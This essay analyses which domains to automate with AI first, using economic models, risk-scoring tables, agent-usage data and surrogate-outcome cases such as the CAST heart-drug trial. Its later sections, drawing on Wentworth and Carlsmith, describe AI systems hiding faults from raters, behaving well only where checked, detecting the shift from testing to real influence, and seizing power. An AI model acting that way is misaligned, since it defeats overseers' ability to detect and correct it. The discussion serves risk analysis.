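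Gans (2024) drops that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If 10% adopt a harmful system, there is a 10% chance that the harm is discovered, and if everyone adopts it, discovery is certain. He contrasts this with "lab learning", in which the chance of discovery doesn't depend on adoption.

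The insurer example illustrates what this changes, if the damage can now strike in either year and discounting is ignored. If the planner cannot learn, they should refuse a system with more than a 20% chance of being harmful, because the expected damage then exceeds the gain of 10. If they can learn and withdraw the system after the first year, they can accept more risk. At a 30% chance of harm, full adoption loses 5 on average in the first year (10 − 0.3 × 50), but it reveals whether the system is harmful. The planner then keeps the system only if it is harmless, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average in the second year. The total is a gain of 2, so the planner should adopt the system everywhere in order to find out. The highest acceptable chance of harm rises from 20% to 33%.

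A 10% pilot performs badly here. It loses 0.5 in the first year, and if nothing goes wrong, the chance that the system is harmful falls only from 30% to about 28%, which is still too high to justify expanding. The pilot would have to cover about 42% of cases for a year without problems to justify expansion, and full adoption would still be better. In the reversible case, Gans's planner always adopts fully or not at all.

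If adoption can't be reversed, partial adoption can again be the best choice. The chance to learn by deploying leads optimistic planners to adopt less at first and mildly pessimistic ones to adopt more. A planner who sees a 15% chance of harm would adopt everywhere if there were nothing to learn, but does best to start at about 71% adoption. A planner who sees a 21% chance would refuse to adopt without the chance to learn, but does best to start at about 47%. At 30%, it isn't worth starting. Some of the solutions printed in Gans's January 2024 manuscript don't follow from its own algebra, so these figures come from maximising the expressions it starts with.

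Gans agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility is a reason for caution. They disagree about whether AI has to be used before its harms can be discovered, and the answer depends on the harm. Simple arithmetic could have shown before Robodebt began that averaging misstates an uneven income. Gans thinks tests before release work well for things that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as medicines and building materials, but he expects them to miss harms that depend on how people react. For example, a test of a new social media algorithm may find only innocuous short-term effects, even though the algorithm later changes how people behave.

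The value of waiting also depends on whether others wait. An insurer that waits while its competitors deploy still learns the truth by watching them, so waiting is worth 7 to it. But if all insurers wait, nobody learns anything, and waiting is worth 0 to each of them. Gans raises the same problem for governments, which can learn from AI policies tried in other countries and so tend to do too little of the learning themselves.

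Preparing for harm can also reduce the need to learn about it. If the insurer could cut the damage from 50 to 25, its expected loss would be 7.5 a year, less than the gain of 10, so it could adopt without a pilot. Gans concludes that where adoption is reversible, reducing harm and adopting early to learn are partial substitutes.

### A test first, then a decision

The case for staging depends on how much a small trial can reveal. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) are more hopeful than Gans because they assume that the first few users reveal the most. If κ is the number of users needed to learn about the harms for certain, the chance of learning from a trial with n users is (n/κ)^α, where α is less than 1. If α is one half, a trial with κ/100 users has a 10% chance of producing an answer, and one with κ/10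 users has a 32% chance. In Gans's model, those chances would be 1% and 10%.

Because of this, some testing is always better than none when a system looks too risky to release at once. This result leaves out the fixed costs of running a test, which in practice would make some systems not worth testing.

They then ask how a regulator could get a developer to test enough. The developer in their model bears little of the harm to others and is more optimistic than the rest of society. Making the developer pay for any damage would solve the problem if everyone agreed about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too soon. A tax charged in advance could correct for the optimism, but the regulator can't see what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be worried to pay less.

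The proposed solution has two stages. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator permits release. Otherwise it requires a beta test with a capped number of users, then uses the results to approve the system for everyone or order its withdrawal. The cap works because it constrains optimistic and pessimistic developers alike, so the regulator doesn't need to tell them apart. It also works when a developer would go bankrupt before paying for a large disaster.

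This is close to a gate controlled by an outside authority. But the model evaluates the outcome using the regulator's own beliefs, so a badly informed regulator would set the wrong cap and it would still count as optimal. The model also assumes that a release can be reversed. If it can't, testing has no role in the model, and the regulator permits or forbids the release based on what it already believes.

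### Harms that hide

In all three models, any harm eventually becomes visible. Acemoglu and Lensman's disaster is obvious when it happens, and Gans's planner is certain to find any harm at full adoption. Guerreiro and his co-authors come closest to modeling indicator corruption, because they allow the harm seen in the short run to differ from the harm in the long run. But they treat the difference as random error that averages out to zero, so early results can be wrong in either direction, whereas indicator corruption always makes them look too good.

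To include this in the insurer's example, let h be the chance that a harmful system looks safe at the end of the first year. If it does, the insurer keeps it, gains another 10 and suffers damage of 50, for a net loss of 40. Since this happens with probability 0.3h, full adoption with the power to withdraw is worth 17 − 12h. That is 11 if half of harmful systems look safe and 5 if all of them do. In the second case, adoption is worth the same as it was without the power to withdraw, because the insurer never sees a reason to use it.

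Hidden harm also makes waiting less valuable. If outside tests miss the same share of harmful systems, h, waiting is worth 7 − 12h, which reaches zero when h is about 58%. Above that, even a perfect test result shouldn't persuade the insurer to adopt. The insurer doesn't know h and can't learn it from good results, because a safe system and a well-hidden harmful one produce the same results. For the same reason, a planner would be wrong to lower μ from 20% to 8% after twenty years without visible harm if the harm were of a kind that never shows. To reduce h, the insurer needs evidence that doesn't pass through the system, such as phone calls to a random sample of people whose claims it refused.

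Small trials are also safe only if the damage they can do is small. If the harm were 5,000 instead of 50, a pilot covering a tenth of claims would be worth 1 + 7 − 0.3 × 500 = −142, so it would not be worth running even if its result were immediate and accurate. Learning by deploying also requires that people survive to use what they learn. All three models add up gains and damages in the same units, and Acemoglu and Lensman note that this may not be appropriate when the damage is human extinction.

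Fast adoption can also cause harm. In the working paper *Too Fast to Adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) models workers who lose routine jobs to AI and queue for a limited number of retraining places. Doubling the speed of adoption doubles the peak rate at which workers join the queue, although the total number displaced stays the same. When the queue gets too long, some people give up on work for good. In the model, the best speed for society is therefore slower than the one firms choose, and it rises with the capacity to retrain. This complicates Gans's case for adopting fast where adoption is reversible, because a firm that can switch off an AI system in a day may still be unable to bring back the people who used to do the job.

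Finally, the models mostly leave out feedback latency. In the two-period versions, a period lasts as long as it takes to learn the truth. For the blocked payments that was about a day, so a company could run a pilot, learn from it and run another within the week. A bank that uses an AI system to make mortgage decisions might need five years for one round. Acemoglu and Lensman give every sector the same λ, so their ideal tax is higher where adoption is harder to reverse but no higher where harms take longer to appear. Their model therefore supports the part of the ordering rule about reversibility, but not the part about feedback.

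## Choosing which domains to automate first

An organisation choosing between uses of AI has to weigh how soon errors become apparent against how easily people can undo them. It also has to consider how far an error would spread and whether anyone could notice it without relying on the AI system.

### Scoring a use

One way to choose is to score each proposed use from 0 to 3 on four criteria, where a high score is a reason to wait. The cut-offs are judgement calls, and a hospital might set stricter ones than a web shop.

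| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback latency | A day or less | Up to a month | Up to a year | Over a year |
| Reversibility | Complete and cheap | Complete but costly | Partial | None |
| Spread of effects | One case | Many cases in one organisation | Other organisations | A whole market or country |
| Independent measurement | Outsiders record every outcome | Outsiders check samples | Outsiders hear only complaints | Only the AI system keeps records |

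The latency score is based on the slowest outcome that matters, including outcomes for outsiders. The Medicare case therefore scores 2 for the agency's 12-week wait, not 0 for the quick answer. The reversibility score depends on what people can still undo when they find the error. A deletion that people usually discover only after the backups have expired scores 3.

Adding up the four scores would hide the worst problems. Fast feedback can't reverse permanent damage, and the ability to undo an error is useless if nobody notices the error. It is safer to rank uses by their worst score and use the total only to break ties. Rough scores for five uses might look like this.

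| Use | Latency | Reversibility | Spread | Measurement | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine software changes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeat prescriptions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Welfare decisions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Automated trading | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Military targeting | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Software scores well because of cases like a web shop changing how it calculates postage at checkout. Automatic tests run in minutes, customers complain the same day, and a programmer can restore the old version. But a change that opens a security hole would score 3 on latency, since years can pass before anyone finds it.

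Trading has feedback just as fast, and the exchange keeps its own record of every trade. But a firm can seldom reverse a trade, as Knight Capital found, so fast feedback usually helps only with later trades. The firm can compensate by limiting the amount at stake. An account with $10,000 and no power to borrow or sell short can't lose more than $10,000. The limit has to work independently of the trading system, which Knight's did not.

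Repeat prescriptions have the same total as trading, 6, but need a different precaution. An AI system that renews a drug a doctor has already chosen may cause harm, such as kidney damage, that appears only months later. Capping the number of patients would help somewhat, but a blood test after a few weeks would help more because it could reveal the damage while doctors can still stop it.

In welfare, speed of feedback favours automating refusals first, but reversibility favours approvals. If an AI system wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant notices within days but may lose a flat before winning an appeal. If it wrongly approves one, nobody complains, and the agency finds out at the next audit. Approvals are the better place to start because an agency can bear an overpayment discovered late more easily than a claimant can bear a missed rent payment. This holds only if the agency is prepared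 to write off modest overpayments. If it demands back money that people have already spent, claimants suffer for the agency's slowness in finding its errors, even when the debts are real, unlike many of those raised under Robodebt.

Military targeting comes last on almost any scoring. An attacker sees the explosion at once but may need months to establish who died, and the other side may retaliate in the meantime. Good test results can also mislead. In CSIS's *Help Wanted*, defence analyst Carol Kuntz gives the example of an algorithm that identifies Russian tanks very accurately but is the wrong one to use in an operation where an ally also drives them. She would keep generative AI (systems that produce new text or images) out of final targeting and firing decisions, at least until its random errors are much better controlled. She also reports a recommendation that the US secretary of defense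 explicitly approve any targeting algorithm for each operation. Having an officer approve each strike is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people under time pressure tend to accept the machine's output.

### Sorting actions instead of whole domains

A single score for "medicine" or "defence" is too crude to be of much use, because most domains include tasks whose errors vary widely in how easily they can be corrected. In defence, for example, a late delivery of truck tyres is much easier to put right than a mistaken strike.

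| Domain | Suitable early | Better left until late |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Correct the layout of a page | Change the code that deletes customer accounts |
| Trading | Trade from a small, capped account | Set the whole firm's positions |
| Prescriptions | Remind patients that a renewal is due | Raise a dose |
| Welfare | Approve claims that meet clear conditions | Stop someone's payments |
| Defence | Order spare parts | Select a target |

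AI systems are also better at shorter tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in its January 2026 Economic Index that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer.

Scoring an action's irreversibility requires considering its effects outside the computer. The insurance paper's scale gives reading a file an irreversibility of 0. Looking up a patient's medical record leaves the record unchanged, but if a clinic's AI system shows it to the wrong person, the clinic can't make that person forget it. When Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of agents' actions from 1 to 10, retrieving patient records for users averaged 4.4, compared with 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications and 2.2 for autonomous cryptocurrency trading.

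Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the source of those ratings and a rough guide to what people have automated so far. It analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Nearly 50% of the calls were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

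This is close to the order the scores give, although nobody imposed it. Anthropic's explanation is that programmers can run code and see whether it works, so they find it easier to trust an agent. Checking work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

The percentages are less reliable than they look, despite the large sample. They cover one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Programming takes many tool calls per job, so counting calls overstates its share of the work. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. In validation tests, Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper limit. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, so some of the cryptocurrency trades may have been simulated.

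A more serious problem for sequencing is that the study treats each action in isolation. If agents took irreversible actions at random in 0.8% of calls, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992^100). Such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so the share of jobs affected would be lower, but the data don't show how much lower.

People also supervise long jobs less closely. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. New users of Claude Code, its programming tool, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have switched from approving to watching. Watching works in programming because many errors appear while the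 programmer is still there, but someone watching an AI system renew prescriptions would see nothing wrong that day.

Newer figures don't show whether agents have moved into slower work since then. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but all are from Claude Code. The company also reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

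### AI research, where each step is easy to undo

AI research looks ideal for early automation because a researcher can change some code, train a small model, compare the results within hours, and restore the old code if they are worse. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a task of this kind, which is to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

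By its own account, Anthropic has already handed over much of the work to Claude. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines regardless of quality. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August, compared with 1% in March. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

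The one outside check on whether this speeds anything up comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. After examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8; The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic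 redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Some acceleration seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

The ordering rule has difficulty with a long series of harmless steps, which can add up to a change no one can reverse. Suppose Claude finds a thousand improvements that each shorten training by 0.1%. No reviewer would have a reason to stop any of them. Together they would cut training time to 37% of the original (0.999^1000), making training 2.7 times as fast. A programmer could reverse any one change in a minute. But reversing all thousand would not restore the old situation, because the researchers would still know the methods, the models trained in the meantime would still exist, and rivals would have responded to them.

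Faster AI research also leaves everyone else with less time to respond. If AI improves twice as fast as before, a regulator that needs two years to write a rule will finish it after AI has made what used to be four years of progress.

Anthropic writes that the rare cases of misalignment in today's models might compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. A change to a training method could then pass its test the same afternoon but cause harm two generations of models later, so the feedback latency that matters is far longer than the test. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code, and estimates that such checks would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This filter is worthwhile but incomplete, and human review has already become a bottleneck. Independent measurement will also weaken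 as Claude takes over more of the writing and checking, because fewer errors will come to light without its help.

A single code change might therefore score 0 or 1 on everything, while automating AI research as a whole scores 3 on latency, reversibility and spread. The obvious remedy is to score the cumulative effect as well as each step, by tracking how fast models are improving and how much of the research people still check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of this kind, including whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety work and whether oversight keeps pace. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic describes these figures as conservative because it classed work that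 helped safety and capability equally as capability work.

Waiting for full automation before acting on the total would be a mistake. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of it. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, warns that extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that evidence about it depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

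The acceleration may also fade. Anthropic thinks progress could stall for lack of new ideas, computing power or electricity, but considers this unlikely. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### When the whole economy takes reversible steps

The same thing could happen across a society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over economies, cultures and governments through ordinary automation, without any AI system plotting to seize power. In this account, these institutions serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. Each job that goes to an AI system weakens that dependence a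 little. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens were represented. The companies earning those profits could use them to influence the law, which would make it harder for citizens to protect their economic position through the state.

A town that hands its permit office to an AI system this year can take it back next year, but doing so becomes much harder once every neighbouring town has done the same, the budget depends on the savings, and nobody has trained as a permit clerk for a decade. Kulveit and his co-authors expect training to stop early, because people and firms have less reason to invest in skills that they expect machines to take over. The supply of people who could take the work back can therefore shrink before AI enters a field. Publishing the order in which fields will be automated could speed this up if students used it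 to decide which careers to avoid.

The usual statistics might not show that people are losing influence over the economy. Kulveit and his co-authors describe an economy that grows quickly and makes people richer while they have less and less say in what it produces.

Their argument rests on incentives, and they say the degree of disempowerment still needs to be estimated. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. If progress stopped before AI could do most human work, firms and governments would still need people, and much of the mechanism would fail. The argument still exposes a gap in the scoring procedure, which assesses one organisation at a time. A hospital that gives 90% of its bookings to an AI system takes a modest risk if nearby hospitals can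 still book by hand. If they all give 90% of their bookings to the same system, a fault could leave patients with nowhere to go, a risk that is visible only when counting across hospitals.

### What the order costs

Delaying automation in medicine and government also does harm. Suppose an AI system for renewing prescriptions would prevent 200 hospital admissions a year if it works as intended, but would cause 1,000 a year if it has a hidden fault. On average, using it reduces admissions if the chance of a fault is below one in six. If the chance is one in ten, each year of delay leads to about 80 more admissions on average. Slow feedback makes that chance very hard to estimate.

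Human doctors and clerks also make mistakes that take a long time to discover, so people who favour faster adoption can fairly object to any rule that compares AI with perfection. The main reason to be stricter with AI is that one system can repeat the same mistake for every patient, whereas mistakes vary from doctor to doctor.

Sorting by action shortens the delay, because a health service can automate reminders and record-keeping years before it automates changes of dose. Some delay would remain under any policy because, as Anthropic notes, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward.

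A less obvious risk of speeding up only the fields that are easy to test is that AI's abilities become more uneven. According to Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, the AI researcher Jason Wei holds that the easier a task is to verify, the better AI can master it. If so, AI will already tend to advance fastest in mathematics, programming and parts of science, and automating those fields first would widen the gap. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, discusses his worry that AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence could lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Tomasik expressed a similar worry in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, that powerful tools could arrive before society has worked out how to use them well.

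Philosophy is close to the worst case for the scoring procedure. No experiment will settle what people owe to future generations, so the wait for feedback never ends, and a strict ordering rule would keep AI out of such questions forever. Even people who take the problem seriously disagree about how much this matters. In the comments on Wei Dai's *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, one reader accepted that neglecting philosophy could lose a great deal of value, but not that a fairly good future requires tremendous philosophical progress.

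Splitting the work into actions helps a little here too. An AI system could look for contradictions in a draft law or list the strongest objections to an ethical argument, and people could check each point before deciding anything. But advice also changes the people who receive it. If an AI system persuades a generation of officials of a bad idea, no one can simply restore their earlier opinions.

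The alternative is to slow AI research so that philosophy and policy have time to catch up, making it an exception to the ordering rule even though its individual steps score well. Anthropic writes that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that everyone could end up less safe if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up.

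## What quick results show about slow outcomes

A hospital that automates its bookings first will have years of booking records before it uses an AI system in treatment decisions. The ordering rule relies on those records to help the hospital decide when to take that step. If they don't help, the hospital will have saved some clerical work but learned nothing about the risks of using AI in treatment.

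### The inference and its premises

The assumption has four parts.

1. When an AI system makes a mistake in fast work, people notice it.
2. They then remove the cause of the mistake, and don't just make it harder to see.
3. Faults that would do harm in slow work also cause mistakes in fast work.
4. If a fault gets through anyway, people can still correct it before the harm becomes too great.

If all four hold, a good record in fast work is a reason to let the system start on slow work.

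Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system has a fault that would do serious harm in slow work. Let t be the chance that such a fault would have come to light during the fast work. After a clean record, the chance that the system has the fault is

0.3 × (1 − t) / (1 − 0.3t)

| Chance that fast work would have exposed the fault (t) | Chance of the fault after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
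| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 0% | 30% |

Doing more fast work raises t only up to a point. If half of the dangerous faults have no effect on bookings, t can't exceed 50%, and the hospital's figure stays at 18% whether it has booked ten thousand appointments or ten million. The rule of three doesn't help, because it bounds the error rate only for the kind of case the system has already handled.

Some faults affect both tasks with quick results and tasks with slow ones. A system that makes things up when it lacks information may invent a patient's allergy as well as an appointment time, so catching this fault in bookings helps people who plan to automate prescriptions. But a system can book appointments perfectly and still overestimate a drug's effect over ten years.

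Results from fast work may also overstate how well AI does in general. Jason Wei holds that AI is best at tasks that are easy to verify, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar point about AI research in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt*. If they are right, an organisation that follows the ordering rule would be watching its AI systems where training has worked best, and should expect them to do worse on other work even if nobody has hidden anything.

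### Faults that stay out of sight

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people will notice the mistakes or repair their causes. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives if this works for AI, so *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) concentrates on how it could fail.

In his first example, a software executive pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages reach his dashboard and docks their pay when more do. The developers stop making the program report its errors, so it fails silently. They may fix a few real bugs, but customers run into more and more problems that nobody at the company sees.

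Wentworth thinks a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has the same effect. People rate an AI system's outputs, and training makes the system produce more of what they rate highly. That favours good answers, but it also favours bad answers whose flaws the raters miss. This happens whenever raters keep overlooking the same things, even if the system isn't clever and doesn't intend anything.

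Feedback comes in degrees, however, and a method can hide some faults while removing others. Suppose a system has 100 visible faults, and a round of training removes 60, hides 30 and leaves 10 in view. Reported faults fall by 90%, while actual faults fall by 60%, which is still a large reduction. Whether people are better off depends on how much more harm a hidden fault does than a visible one. If a visible fault does one unit of harm and a hidden one does h, total harm goes from 100 to 10 + 30h, which is an improvement only if h is below 3. For a booking system, h might well be below 3, but Wentworth is mainly concerned with faults that could end in catastrophe, for which h would be enormous. He also thinks that companies will repair the faults their customers can see, even without encouragement from safety researchers.

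His next examples concern people who don't know what to look for. Someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and publishes the plans. They never think to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, though the system would have told them. They could run the generator for years without finding out. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which Collingridge also wrote about. Engines ran more smoothly on it straight away, but a test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal the damage.

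Asking an AI system which questions to ask only partly solves the problem. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy's technician make gunpowder by a process that looks like witchcraft. One AI adviser tells him the powder will explode, and another tells him the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right, and the only experiment he can run involves mixing explosives from a recipe he doesn't understand. A hospital whose experience is with bookings would be in a similar position, since that experience teaches staff to recognise booking errors.

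Wentworth's last point, taken from Christiano, is that trial and error can reveal how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. Likewise, a police force can learn by experiment that it can reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it. This is a problem for the third premise in particular, because a system that people have selected for its effect on quick measurements may also produce excellent measurements in slow work, with little effect on what they care about.

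Wentworth considers the objection that real organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity is still here. He answers that 20th-century abilities made it hard to wipe out the species. He may be right about extinction, but he thereby concedes that people usually survive ordinary hidden problems, and most decisions about what to automate next involve problems of that kind.

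### Learning before a decisive trial

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives another reply to Wentworth in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He accepts that some failure might be final, but points out that people could learn from earlier ones, for example by catching an AI system trying and failing to seize power. He also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised under less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to the real thing. The same approach would work for AI only if low-stakes work resembles high-stakes work closely enough. Carlsmith leaves open whether it does, though he mentions an important reason for doubt, which is that AI systems might actively resist people's attempts to learn about their motives.

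*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) roughly estimates the risks in an optimistic case, in which a very careful team keeps improving a roughly human-level system that already accepts correction most of the time. The estimated chance of ruin is 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the team is aiming for. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Wentworth is sure the approach fails, and the essay claims only that he can't know that.

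Much of their disagreement is about whether behaviour reveals aims. If a beaver builds a dam over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, we learn something about what the beaver wants. Unlike the beaver, an AI system might know it is being tested, so its behaviour may reveal less about its aims. Wentworth replies more broadly that people who measure something easy in order to learn about something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related, so they may not even revise their beliefs in the right direction. He makes an exception for fields where enough customers can recognise a bad product. Most of the work the ordering rule would automate first is in such fields, so he need not object to the order itself, only to drawing conclusions from that work about anything else.

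Some researchers have become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article maintains that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* makes it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let people change course if they find they have deployed a misaligned model. This approach depends on the fourth premise, that correction is possible.

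A large part of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is about whether correction works. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money, take over infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that people will manage to contain them. A frightening incident could then lead to recalls, new laws, international agreements or bans that would have seemed impossible beforehand. One of his precedents is the retreat from nuclear power in the United States after serious accidents, though he suspects the retreat did more harm than good.

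Carlsmith also explains how correction could fail. AI might improve so fast that people don't have time to learn from one incident before the next. People might also treat only the symptom, as the repairs in Christiano's story do. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will catch, so a drop in incidents may not mean that anybody has solved the problem. Even clear warnings may not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about it in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem.

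He also thinks there is less room for error than in most engineering. A collapsed bridge does limited damage and then the damage stops, while an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory keeps spreading and becomes harder to contain. Experience in fast domains is a poor guide to harm of this kind. When a system wrongly blocks payments, waiting twice as long to respond means about twice as many errors. A harm that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in 30 days and about a millionfold in 60. A hospital might reasonably accept taking a month to respond to booking errors, then discover in another domain that a month is far too long.

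The inference fails if a system behaves well only where people check it. Such a system would behave best on fast work, which people check most thoroughly because checking it takes little time and effort. In the calculation above, t would be zero, and the 30% chance of a fault would still be 30% after any number of good results. Repairing the mistakes it did make could even make things worse by training it to recognise where the checks are. Moving it gradually towards slow work wouldn't solve this either. Carlsmith points out that a sophisticated system might notice the change from testing to real influence. It might also notice the change from bookings to treatment.

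Even then, the hospital would have learned from the fast work whether anyone reads the alerts, how long managers take to admit a mistake, and whether the clerks can still book by hand. Knight Capital might have discovered on a harmless task that its employees ignored automatic e-mails. Such findings about staff don't depend on whether the AI system is honest, and they apply to slow work as well.

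### The heart drugs that worked on the chart

In one well-measured case from medicine, a quick result misled doctors about a slower outcome. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system and cause extra beats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Doctors could record extra beats with a portable monitor, and some drugs reduced them, so those drugs seemed likely to save lives.

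The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its investigators first gave the drugs openly to find patients who responded. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*, a response meant suppressing 80–90% of the arrhythmia. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) explains that only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Everyone in the main trial had therefore already had a good result on the surrogate measure.

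After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators had already stopped this part of the trial.

Other early signs would not have revealed the extra deaths. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports that fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and other non-fatal problems were equally common in both groups. A doctor with 20 such patients could expect fewer than two deaths in ten months with the drugs and fewer than one without them. Nobody could spot that difference in a single practice, especially when the monitors showed steadier hearts, and detecting it took a comparison group and almost 1,500 patients.

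A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, shows how a measurement can improve because the worst cases drop out of it. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how Cowley and colleagues gave the drug to 48 people with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Six weeks later, 9 patients on the drug and 1 on the placebo had died. The researchers could still record the hearts of only half the treated group. Of those 24 patients, 2 had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of the 34 they could still record on the placebo. They concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent, and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. A company that judges an AI help desk by surveying its current customers makes a similar mistake, because the people it served worst have left.

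In both cases, people misjudged how the surrogate was connected to the outcome, even though the drugs could not deceive them.

People can also overgeneralize from bad results. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts that CAST justified a warning against giving flecainide to patients like those in the trial, but criticizes doctors for then avoiding it in patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that it harmed them. An AI failure in one slow domain could likewise lead people to avoid AI in another without direct evidence of harm there.

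### Working code and rejected research

In software, AI's effect has so far looked smaller the closer the measurement is to the user. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. The extra code may still be good, since downloads may take time to catch up and users have limited time to try new software. But the results suggest that the volume of code is a poor measure of the benefit to people outside the company.

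The pattern looks similar in research, though the evidence is much thinner. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies in which AI agents did all the engineering, but the research's original authors rejected both results. Engineering gives quick feedback. It takes longer to establish whether a finding is sound and worth knowing, and even the original authors' verdict is only an early indication. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that AI agents can succeed at the part of a job that gives quick feedback and still fail at the slower part.

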